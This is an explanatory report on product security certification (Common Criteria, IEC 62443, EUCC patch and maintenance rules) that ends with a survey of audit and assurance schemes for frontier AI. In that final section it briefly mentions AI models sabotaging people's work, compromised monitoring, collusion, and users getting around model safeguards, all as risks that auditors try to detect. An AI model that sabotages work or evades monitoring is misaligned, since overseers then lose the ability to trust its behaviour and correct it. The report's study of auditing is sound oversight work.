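These figures need caution because the four certified shares add up to 65%, nine points short of the 74% headline figure, and the post does not explain the gap. If the shares are roughly right, at most 18% of the product families, or about eight of the 45, had an ISASecure certificate. Even if the missing nine points were all ISASecure certificates, the share would be 27%. Most of the certified products had passed Achilles instead.

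Achilles tests how well a device handles malformed network messages. A controller could pass this test and still let anyone on the network change its program, because a message can be correctly formed without needing a password. OT:ICEFALL therefore shows, for most of its sample, that buyers can mistake a narrow robustness test for a general security certificate.

The smaller group is more troubling for IEC 62443. Wetzels and colleagues state that some products certified to the standard had flaws that its requirements should have excluded. They also found uncertified products that vendors advertised as following IEC 62443, in some cases up to SL 3 or SL 4. The paper does not match specific flaws to certified products, so readers cannot check whether a given flaw was inside the evaluated scope or violated a requirement at the certified level.

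### How a security function can exist and not work

Wetzels and colleagues put much of the blame on functional testing, in which an assessor confirms that a feature exists without trying to defeat it. Suppose the engineering software for the chlorine controller asks for a password and refuses a wrong one. The assessor marks the authentication requirement as met. But if only the software on the engineer's laptop checks the password, an attacker can write a small program that sends commands straight to the controller.

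*Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, 2023) describes Siemens's WinCC OA, a system for monitoring and controlling industrial plants. Until version 3.17, it checked credentials on the user's side by default, so an attacker who used its internal protocol directly could skip the login. In other products, the device checked the password but then trusted any later message that appeared to come from the same network address, which an attacker could fake.

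An assessor could find such flaws by studying the protocol, but many are proprietary and undocumented. Without the source code or a specification, the assessor has to reconstruct the protocol from recorded traffic and the program's machine code. Industrial Cyber reports that this took Forescout's researchers between one day and two working weeks for a single protocol, and five to six months of work for complex systems. The shorter times would fit within an ordinary evaluation, so for the simpler products the obstacle was probably the scheme's rules rather than the time required.

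Wetzels and colleagues also criticise how requirements accumulate. A controller's basic login function may pass at SL 1, where the concern is accidental misuse. When the supplier later applies for a higher level, the assessor will probably focus on the added requirements and not retest the login against a stronger attacker. This is their inference, not an observed practice, but it is consistent with ISASecure's rules, under which higher levels add functions but hardly change the vulnerability scan.

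### Certified processes and old products

There is even less evidence on whether certifying a supplier's development process leads to fewer or milder vulnerabilities. Looking back at OT:ICEFALL and earlier research into flaws in networking software, Wetzels and Hassanien found that at least two vendors of vulnerable products had certificates for their development process under part 4-1. The products were older than the certificates, so the finding shows that a buyer can infer little from a supplier's certificate about products the supplier designed before receiving it. It is not evidence that the process fails when engineers follow it.

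A better test is how certified suppliers fix flaws now, since part 4-1 requires them to find the root cause and look for related problems. According to Wetzels and Hassanien, some certified organisations still release incomplete patches. They also describe a controller from Yokogawa, one of the OT:ICEFALL vendors, in which researchers found hard-coded passwords on the same interface several times over about four years, after the vendor had repaired each case separately. They do not say whether Yokogawa had a process certificate, and they concede that only a quantitative study could show whether such lapses are isolated or systematic.

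OT:ICEFALL has no useful comparison group either. About a quarter of the product families had no certificate, and every family, certified or not, had trivial vulnerabilities. The certified ones might have had fewer or milder flaws, but Forescout's researchers did not publish separate results for certified and uncertified products. Forescout also sells network monitoring for plants, so it benefits when owners distrust their devices, although vendors and CISA had a chance to examine the individual findings.

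### The case that evaluation helps

Vulnerability databases miss one of the main benefits of evaluation, because they usually omit flaws that vendors fix before release. In Patel's examples of flaws found during testing, a device silently accepts an old version of an encryption protocol that it should reject, or trusts a chain of security certificates that the evaluator has deliberately broken. Attackers could use either flaw to get into the connection between the device and its administrator.

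Vendors do not repair every such fault, because they can sometimes drop the claim instead. There is no public count of how many flaws evaluation removes.

When GAO studied the American scheme in 2006, people involved in it reported similar benefits. They said that evaluations had exposed flaws in security features, which vendors then corrected, and that some vendors had improved their development processes in ways that could help later products. Some of these people made their living from the scheme, and GAO pointed out that the scheme lacked performance measures and had difficulty documenting its effectiveness.

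The smart card sector probably has the best claim to effective testing. Through a European working group called JHAS, laboratories, chip makers, card makers and certification bodies maintain a shared catalogue of attack methods and their own guidance on scoring attacks. When somebody invents a new way to extract a key, the group can add it to the attacks every laboratory has to try, so it should become a routine test for the next generation of chips. General software products have no catalogue or guidance as specific as this.

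The Titan researchers provide some indirect support. They found it so difficult to attack a protected commercial chip without inside knowledge that they first practised on a more accessible smart card with the same cryptographic code. Such resistance took deliberate engineering, which certification probably encouraged. But bank and government customers also demanded secure chips, so manufacturers might have built the same protections without certification.

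Certification records can also help researchers find the cause of a flaw, and other products that may share it, after the flaw becomes public. The Minerva researchers traced the likely cause of the leak through the card's certificate and the Security Target of the library it used. The Titan researchers spent between half a day and a day searching by hand for certificates of similar products. Janovsky and colleagues' program did the search in 15 minutes and found 15 further certificates that referred to the vulnerable library, though some of those products may not be affected. Uncertified products rarely come with a public list of their security components.

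Industrial Cyber reports Forescout's view that standards have greatly improved how industrial plants manage risk and design their networks, but have done less to improve how individual products are developed. That is plausible, since a plant owner can divide a network into zones now, but some old controllers will take decades to wear out.

### No demonstrated causal effect

No study has shown that certification makes products more secure. The sec-certs correlations could reflect a modest benefit from certification, careful vendors choosing higher levels, or both. ROCA and OT:ICEFALL show that certified products can have serious flaws, but a scheme could miss these and still prevent many others.

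Researchers could test this directly by giving independent testers two versions of the same product, the one the vendor first delivered to the laboratory and the one that earned the certificate, without telling them which was which. If the testers spent the same number of days on each, the difference in what they found would show how much the evaluation had improved the product. The test would miss improvements the vendor made before the evaluation in order to pass, which may be the larger effect. To measure those, researchers would need products from before and after a certification requirement took effect, along with similar products that the requirement did not cover. Vendors and laboratories already have many of the old versions, but they would have to agree to let outsiders attack the products and publish the results.

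## What happens to a certificate when the product changes

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, but vendors keep releasing new versions, many of them to fix security flaws. A buyer who insists on the certified version may therefore be running less secure code than one who installs a newer, uncertified version.

### To patch or to stay certified

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the certified version of the firewall, 5.1, and the vendor fixes it a week later in version 5.1.1. An agency that runs the firewall can install 5.1.1, which no laboratory has examined, or keep 5.1, with a flaw that any attacker can read about. Patel describes fleets of certified products as divided between these two states, because schemes approve updates more slowly than attackers exploit flaws. The choice is not rare, since about 40% of the cases fell within the certificate's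 period of validity when Janovsky and colleagues matched certified products to known vulnerabilities.

Patching is usually better for security. It fixes a known flaw, and version 5.1.1 probably differs from 5.1 in only a small amount of code, so most of the laboratory's findings should still hold. But an agency whose purchasing rules require certified products may have trouble justifying the patch.

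The firewall can also leave its evaluated configuration without a software change. An administrator might turn on a diagnostic setting to trace a fault and forget to turn it off. The firewall gives no warning, and Patel points out that nobody is responsible for watching for such changes. He recommends that vendors add a command that reports whether a device is still in its evaluated configuration, similar to the indicator that cryptographic modules have had for years. The command would reveal the forgotten setting, but it would not make version 5.1.1 certified.

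### Assurance continuity step by step

Assurance continuity is the procedure for extending a Common Criteria certificate to a changed product. The Common Criteria Development Board's *Assurance Continuity* (CCDB, 2021) sets out the minimum that schemes must do for other countries to recognise the result. The Common Criteria Portal's *CCRA Supporting Documents* page lists a newer version from February 2024. The Swedish scheme follows that version, and its *Assurance Continuity* (CSEC, 2025) still describes maintenance and re-evaluation as the two ways to cover an updated product.

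In the 2021 text, the procedure for the firewall would run as follows.

1. The vendor lists every change since the certified version, both to the firewall and to the environment in which it develops the firewall.
2. It goes through the assurance components one at a time and works out which evidence each change affects, such as the interface specification, the manuals or the test records.
3. It updates that evidence, tests the new version, and explains its conclusions in an Impact Analysis Report.
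4. The scheme that issued the certificate reads the report and decides whether the changes are minor or major. It can also consider other factors, such as the time since certification.
5. If the changes are minor, the scheme adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a short Maintenance Report. A laboratory takes part only if the vendor has changed its development environment, and it re-examines only the components affected.
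6. If the changes are major, a laboratory re-evaluates the firewall, reusing earlier results that still apply. The scheme then issues a new certificate, and the new version becomes the baseline for later changes.

Even a small update needs this paperwork. According to a 2025 maintenance report from CCEVS, the American scheme, a vendor of software for issuing digital certificates wrote an Impact Analysis Report to move version 8.0 from patch level 0.3 to 0.4. The maintenance report cites scheme guidance from 2008.

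### Minor or major

CCDB gives examples of each kind of change but no fixed method for telling them apart.

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling in the design documents | minor |
| Changing software outside the TOE boundary without changing its interface | minor |
| Changing the source code of an EAL1 product | minor |
| Moving to a new version-control tool | minor, if other assurance measures are unaffected |
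| Adding or removing a functional requirement | major |
| Many small changes that together affect security | major |
| Fixing a bug | either |

The last row matters most to the agency. CCDB says nobody can predict how much of a product a bug fix will change or how it will affect assurance. atsec's *A Multi-Level Model for Common Criteria Certificate Maintenance* likewise says that extreme cases are easy to classify but cases in between can be very hard.

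A change to the source code is minor at EAL1 because the evaluators never asked for the source code, so their evidence is unaffected. At EAL4 the source code is part of the evidence, so the same patch may take longer to get through the scheme. Buyers who wanted more assurance may therefore wait longest for a certified fix.

Maintenance is also generally limited to two years from certification, though a scheme can change that limit. In Japan, an approved update does not extend the certificate's validity, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*. IPA also tells vendors who have used maintenance several times to check the total change since the original evaluation. Otherwise a vendor could replace most of a product through a series of minor changes.

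Under maintenance, the scheme considers only whether the vendor's changes have weakened the product, and ignores attacks invented since certification. A vendor that wants the product checked against newer attacks can ask for a re-assessment, in which the laboratory repeats its vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product. If the product passes and the vendor publishes the report, the scheme extends the certificate. If the product fails, the vendor must either reveal the lower AVA_VAN level it reached or lose the certificate. This stops a vendor from hiding a bad result, but re-assessment is voluntary, so a vendor that expects to fail can choose not to request it.

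### What 25 maintenance updates contained

Janovsky and colleagues searched for products with a vulnerability disclosed between certification and a later maintenance update. They read the 25 updates they found. All included some analysis of vulnerabilities, but three things troubled the researchers.

One update changed the manual so that administrators would leave a vulnerable feature at its default setting, which was off. The flaw apparently remained in the product, so the product's safety depended on administrators following the instructions.

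Another update fixed three vulnerabilities that had already been public when the product was certified three years earlier. The evaluators may have missed them or decided that attackers could not exploit them in the evaluated configuration.

In several other updates, vendors dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the TOE. They gave their reasons in the Impact Analysis Reports, which they share only with the scheme. The vendors may have been right. A flaw in the firewall's cloud console, for example, does not affect the part that the laboratory evaluated. But a customer who uses the console still has the flaw and cannot check the vendor's reasoning.

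The study does not show how common these problems are, because the researchers chose updates that followed a vulnerability and did not count how often each problem occurred. They also looked at 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal, and found recorded vulnerabilities for only two of the products. Vendors therefore seem to give up certificates early mostly for other reasons.

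### Certifying how a vendor handles flaws

Because a laboratory cannot test future patches, Common Criteria has a flaw remediation family, ALC_FLR, for examining how the vendor will produce them. At the lowest of its three grades, the vendor needs procedures for tracking reported flaws and telling users about corrections. The second grade adds a way for users to report flaws and safeguards against corrections that introduce new ones. At the third, the vendor must respond promptly and send corrections automatically to registered users. No EAL includes ALC_FLR, which concerns the vendor's procedures more than the quality of any particular fix.

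TS 9569 (ISO/IEC, 2023), an extension to Common Criteria, deals with patches more directly. It adds a component, ALC_PAM.1, for evaluating the vendor's patch management during the initial evaluation, and a template for reporting a patch's relevance to security. ISCI WG1's *proposal for new SAR components and Packages in CC for Patch Management* would also add patch management to site certification, which covers a development site separately from any product. A vendor could then presumably use one audit of its patch process for several products.

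Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 already makes flaw handling compulsory, including a periodic review of how the supplier deals with reported flaws. It also requires suppliers to deliver patches in good time and to provide documentation about updates to other software that the product depends on. For example, if the engineering software for the chlorine controller runs on Windows, the water company needs to know whether a Windows patch will stop it working.

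The requirements apply to both new and existing products until the end of a product's life. ISASecure's process certificate lasts three years, so a supplier has to return to the auditors to keep it. Renewal could be more informative than the first audit, because by then the supplier should have records of real flaws and how long customers waited for the fixes. But between audits, a supplier could release dozens of patches without an auditor seeing any of them.

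### Validity and patches under EUCC

The EU scheme imposes stricter duties after certification than the Common Criteria arrangement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) limits a certificate to five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. The vendor must promise that every product it sells under the certificate is "strictly identical" to the certified one, so it cannot simply sell version 5.1.1 of a firewall under the certificate for version 5.1.

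The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), defines a major change as one that "may adversely impact" the assurance behind the certificate. According to its recitals, a major change, such as a fix for an exploitable vulnerability, should require re-evaluation. The patch that the agency needs most urgently is therefore among those that need the most work before the certificate can cover them. Such a patch needs re-evaluation because it alters security code, often in a hurry, and may introduce a new vulnerability.

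EUCC as adopted in 2024 reduces the delay by letting a vendor include a patch procedure in the certification. The vendor can then deploy a fix for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory re-evaluates the product. The agency gets the patch promptly, but the laboratory may find a problem with it after installation.

Vendors must also monitor vulnerability information about their certified products, including known dependencies. This could help in cases like ROCA, where the flaw was in a library that many products shared. The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and the vendor must then notify its customers and stop advertising the product as certified. If a product fails a re-assessment, the amendment says the certification body should withdraw its certificate, though it may issue a new one with a different scope. CCDB's rules are more lenient because they let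 a vendor keep the certificate if it publishes the result.

National authorities must check at least 4% of certificates each year, chosen according to risk. If they chose 4% at random instead, a certificate valid for five years would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.96⁵) of being checked at least once. Most vendors can therefore expect no check from these authorities unless their products look risky or somebody complains.

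### Software that changes every week

All these procedures assume that each version of a product lasts for a while. If the firewall vendor releases a new version every week and an evaluation takes six months, the certified version is about 26 releases old when the certificate arrives. Customers of a cloud service cannot choose to stay on the certified version, because the vendor runs one copy for everybody and keeps changing it. Patel notes a similar difficulty with machine learning components, which become new versions whenever their learned parameters change.

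He suggests two solutions but says neither is ready for use in a scheme. One is to certify the process that produces the releases and evaluate a sample of them. For the firewall, auditors would examine who can change the code, which tests run automatically, and what stops a release that fails them. Unlike a product certificate, this certificate would cover next week's release, but the buyer would lose an independent verdict on the release it installs.

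Sampling releases is a reasonable check for persistent flaws but a poor one for a flaw that appears in only one release. Suppose the laboratory picks four of the year's 52 weekly releases at random. If a flaw is in only one release, the chance of picking that release is 4/52, or about 8%. If the flaw stays in the code for 13 releases, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 70%. The laboratory still has to find the flaw in the release it picks.

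The other solution is to certify a small core that seldom changes and let the vendor change everything around it. In the firewall, the core might be the packet filter, key storage, and the code that checks updates. CCDB's rules already allow something close to this, since a change outside the TOE is usually minor if the interface stays the same. Patel advises vendors to design products so that security patches touch the evaluated functions as little as possible.

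Certifying only a stable core leaves the buyer without assurance about the part of the product that changes most. An attacker who steals an administrator's session through a flaw in the login page can switch off the filtering with valid commands, which the certified core will execute. Vendors would also have another reason to draw the TOE boundary narrowly. If the flaw is in the core itself, the agency still has to choose between patching and staying certified.

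### How far a process certificate reaches

The strongest argument for a hybrid scheme is that product tests cover a version that customers will soon replace, while process requirements also affect later versions. Common Criteria already depends on the vendor's process more than its levels suggest. CCDB assumes that schemes have "an appropriate level of trust in the developer", and the vendor does all the testing for a minor change to the product. Requiring ALC_FLR or a patch management component at every level would give schemes a better reason to trust the developer.

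But a process certificate is weak evidence about any one release. The research on industrial products found that some suppliers with certified processes still ship incomplete patches. The risk is probably greatest with urgent fixes, because engineers are short of time and may skip their usual review. An auditor who looks at a few records every three years could easily miss the skipped review.

A scheme could narrow this gap by requiring evidence for each release. The vendor might publish a signed record showing that a second engineer had reviewed the changes and that the required tests had passed, and the agency's systems could reject any update without one. This would expose a skipped review, but the agency still couldn't tell from the record whether the engineer had reviewed the changes carefully.

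An independent tester therefore still has to attack the product periodically, and should do so more often when more of it changes. If the vendor rewrites a third of the firewall in a year, the original evaluation is evidence about at most the other two-thirds, and even there the new code may interact with the old in untested ways.

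## Tiered assurance schemes for AI developers and models

AI companies change their models and the software around them so often that an auditor's findings can be out of date within days or weeks. Even so, researchers and companies have proposed several tiered scales for AI. These grade how deeply outsiders have examined a company, how strong an attacker its security should stop, or how dangerous a model's abilities are, so a company could rank high on one scale and low on another.

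### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a frontier AI company. "Frontier" here means that the company's general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. Several co-authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that already test models for AI companies and could gain business if the scheme caught on.

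The auditor would verify the company's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and good industry practice. The audit would cover the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company's risks. In Common Criteria terms, this is the danger of defining the target of evaluation (TOE) too narrowly. The public chatbot may be well controlled while employees use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still contribute to harm when other software connects it to tools and sets it a long task. An intruder may also be able to copy the model from the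 company's own servers, even if the public interface is secure.

At higher levels, auditors get more time and access, and they take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | a few weeks to a few months | queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to defeat the safeguards; interviews with key staff |
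| AAL-2, moderate assurance | months at least | partial view of the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff from several departments | repeating a sample of the company's own tests; extensive adversarial testing; checking that the audited model is the deployed one; comparing policy with practice |
| AAL-3, high assurance | several years | full access to all models, training data, processes and decisions | automated monitoring of models and computing use; research on the models' internal workings; review of major decisions as they happen |
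| AAL-4, very high assurance | continuous | tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; training data, model weights and physical facilities | hardware verification; unannounced inspections; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers |

The next table gives the problems that auditors should and should not expect to find at each level, and the conditions on their independence.

| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect | Independence and payment |
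|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | standard disclosure of conflicts of interest; the company may pay |
| AAL-2 | negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | accredited auditors, cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue, disclosed terms; the company may pay |
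| AAL-3 | most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or collusion; compromised hardware supply chains | someone other than the audited company must pay |
| AAL-4 | deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | government probably takes part; no separate rule on payment |

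A company might claim that it tests every model for its ability to assist cyberattacks before employees start using it. At AAL-1, the auditors spend three weeks testing one model and read the company's policy. They can report that they found no dangerous capability in that time, but they have to accept the company's word about its other models. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check the records to see whether managers followed the policy for this release. At either level, the auditors will probably miss a model that the company has trained in secret. They should find it at AAL-3, because they can compare the company's computing use with its declared training runs. At AAL-4, they assume that the company may have falsified those records, and they inspect the hardware.

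An AAL grades confidence in an audit's findings, so auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Two companies audited at AAL-2 may also have met different requirements, because Brundage and colleagues keep the level separate from the standards the auditor applies.

### Cost, feasibility and payment

Brundage and colleagues estimate "with very high uncertainty" that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, close to the old estimates for an EAL4 evaluation. AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year. These figures are not market prices, and nobody could have observed a price for AAL-3 or AAL-4.

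In January 2026 they thought companies could achieve AAL-1 immediately, and AAL-2 by the first half of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at that point. They thought auditors might be ready for AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

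Audited companies are banned from paying their auditors only from AAL-3 upwards. The conflict of interest therefore remains at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels that auditors can hope to use soon, although AAL-2 has stricter safeguards against it. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger and want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. Insurers could pay, a regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. They do not choose between these because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

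Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that a market for auditors can work. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to another. Government certification of the agencies did not prevent this, because any penalty would come years later and be too small to threaten the firm. Scholl criticizes proposals in which companies choose among licensed verifiers and gain some protection from liability in return. His objection is weaker against AAL-3, where the audited company does not pay the auditor, but it applies fully to a company that shops for an AAL-1 audit.

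### The precedents behind the levels

AALs resemble EALs, but Brundage and colleagues do not present Common Criteria as their model. For the idea of levels, they cite the difference between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance in other kinds of audit, and the use of reasonable assurance in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also draw on arms control verification for AAL-4, because they think governments might one day need that level to check an agreement between the United States and China.

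An appendix to the paper compares six domains: food safety testing, consumer product safety, safety-critical systems engineering, aviation safety, penetration testing and financial auditing. Neither Common Criteria nor IEC 62443 is among them. Penetration testing is the closest, and the paper concludes from it that auditors should actively attack a system and not rely on checklists. The paper also mentions ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2, an audit of a service company's controls, as conventional security checks that some AI developers already buy.

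The biggest step in the scale, between AAL-2 and AAL-3, reflects the distinction financial auditors make between errors and fraud. Brundage and colleagues note that these auditors have a weak record of detecting fraud. The two lower levels are therefore mainly for finding mistakes and negligence, while the two higher ones are meant to expose a company trying to deceive its auditors.

### Levels of evaluator access

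A second scale from January 2026 grades only the access that outside evaluators get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it, and time. Two of the paper's five authors, Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

With black-box access, evaluators can send questions to the model and read its answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, they can examine all of its internal calculations and retrain it for their tests.

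Such access matters because a model may refuse to write an attack program that it is able to write, and evaluators who can test only the public version may mistake the refusal for inability. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals, lets evaluators tell the two apart, and a company can provide one without giving access to the model's internals. Deeper access can reveal further capabilities that questions alone do not, but it has risks for the company. For example, someone could use the next-word probabilities to work out the model's size, which may be a trade secret.

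Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in capabilities.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the results.

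They match these levels to the terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The match is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

Short timelines can limit an evaluation as much as restricted access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025. The taxonomy distinguishes evaluations of that length from those of more than 20 business days. The longer evaluations give evaluators time to design new tests and repeat old ones.

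An access level doesn't measure how well the evaluators used their access. A skilled team with AL1 might find more than an inexperienced one with AL3. The terms also aren't standardized. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as black-box access but include the model's raw scores for possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues would probably count as grey-box. Because AL1 and AAL-1 differ, a contract should list the specific access provided as well as name a level.

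### The attacker that security should withstand

Anyone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels for protecting weights, each defined by the attacker that the developer should be able to stop.

| RAND security level | Attacker |
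|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | the most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations |

RAND and IEC 62443 both abbreviate their levels to SL, which can cause confusion. RAND's levels apply to the developer's own defences, so a controller's SL-C 4 rating is not evidence that an AI company could protect its weights at RAND's level 4.

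The higher levels are hard to verify. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a test team breaks in easily, the defences are clearly too weak to stop an attacker of similar skill. But if a team imitating a foreign intelligence service fails, the real service might still succeed. Testing at the highest levels is also expensive because few people have the necessary skills.

A later RAND team considered how to get developers to adopt strong security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They describe four options for AI:

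- Congress could make security standards mandatory for developers of high-risk models. A new government body would inspect companies and carry out its own penetration tests, and the goals would include protection against foreign states.
- Federal agencies could buy AI only from authorised developers, with High, Medium and Low tiers based on the sensitivity of the data and the possible impact.
- An industry consortium could certify developers.
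- Companies could regulate themselves and cooperate with the government on particular problems.

The industry certificate looks most like a product security scheme. A developer would register its model and undergo a third-party audit and a committee review, and the committee would list the certificate in a public registry. Mitch and colleagues expect it to provide only medium-low security, because a consortium that relies on volunteers cannot ask too much of them. They expect the most security from mandatory standards, which would also burden companies the most. All four options are illustrations for policymakers, and the High, Medium and Low tiers are not a version of RAND's five levels.

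### Capability thresholds

AI developers have their own tiers, which grade how hazardous a model is. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two thresholds, High and Critical. Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, is built around published plans for improving safety and reports on risk.

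Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, report that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic crossed these thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In response, the companies applied stronger protections to the models' use and to the security of their systems.

A higher tier on this scale means a more dangerous model with more safeguards. Unlike a higher EAL or AAL, it does not mean that anyone has examined the model or the safeguards more closely. A model may also be placed in a low tier because the tests were poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The developer usually runs the decisive tests, and it also writes the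 thresholds and can revise them.

A model's hazard level could determine how deeply auditors examine it and how much evidence they require. Charnock and colleagues already suggest deeper access for models with larger jumps in capability. An auditor working at AAL-2 could also check whether a company had followed its own threshold policy before a release.

### Which schemes combine process and product requirements

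For AI, a process requirement might be that a safety committee approves each release, and a product requirement might be that the model refuses to help make a nerve agent even when a user tries to trick it.

| Scheme | What a higher level means | Process requirements | Product requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | more confidence in the audit's findings | yes, taken from laws, standards and company policies | yes, from the same sources |
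| Evaluator access levels | more access and information | none for the developer's own work | none; they describe the conditions of a test |
| RAND's security levels | a stronger attacker | yes, such as controls on staff | yes, but for the systems that hold the weights |
| Capability thresholds | a more dangerous model | yes, in the safeguards they trigger | yes, in the safeguards they trigger |

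The AALs most resemble a hybrid scheme like Common Criteria, because auditors examine both the systems and the organisation that builds them. However, they have no equivalent of the Common Criteria catalogues. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI audits are detailed enough yet, so criteria have to be assembled for each audit.

Gomez and colleagues give a practical reason for combining the two kinds of requirement. They sort what an internal audit can examine into three layers and estimate how quickly the evidence about each goes out of date. Evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because users find new ways around its safeguards and the company releases new models (about every 110 days, by a figure they cite). Evidence about surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, lasts longer. Evidence about governance,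 such as who can stop a release, lasts longest and costs least, but is the least direct guide to what a model will do. They conclude that auditing all three layers is the most resilient approach, though it has the highest total cost. They based their ratings on judgement rather than measurement.

### What evaluators have tried so far

The external evaluations that companies already commission are roughly at AAL-1, according to Fortune (2026), but Brundage and colleagues place only some very recent ones there. Their survey of the field in January 2026 shows that it was far from the higher levels. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks. In the deepest evaluations that Brundage and colleagues knew of, evaluators could query the model, read its reasoning and some internal documents, use helpful-only versions, and obtain private assurances from the company. Brundage and colleagues knew of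 one staff interview. Companies sometimes updated a model during an evaluation, invalidating the earlier results.

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has also reviewed some safety documents. Anthropic asked it to review a pilot report on the risk that two Claude models would sabotage people's work, and METR examined the company's methods and evidence. It has also read an unredacted safety document, which allowed it to comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. This is useful because outsiders cannot see what was removed.

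Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI has planned pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor. A shortage of staff may limit growth the most. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes.

### Who demands outside audits

Buyers created much of the demand for Common Criteria certificates, and Brundage hopes for something similar in AI. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he expects large companies to ask for audits before relying on a model and insurers to ask for them before writing a policy. So far, the clearest demands have come from lawmakers and from the AI companies' own pledges.

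In the EU, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first American state law to require large AI developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain many of the same duties but no annual audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028.

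Each developer covered by the act must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, protecting its systems and governing itself, and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Much of the audit will probably concern process requirements, because the auditor has to establish whether the company followed the act and its own framework. A company with a vague framework may be easier to audit than one with a precise framework.

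California has started by regulating AI auditors. Two laws completed their passage on 9 September 2026, one on registering AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) and one on independent verification organisations (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 prohibits anyone who is not on the state register from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on these bills. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for the verification organisations. In Virginia, a legislative commission is still studying how to license auditors.

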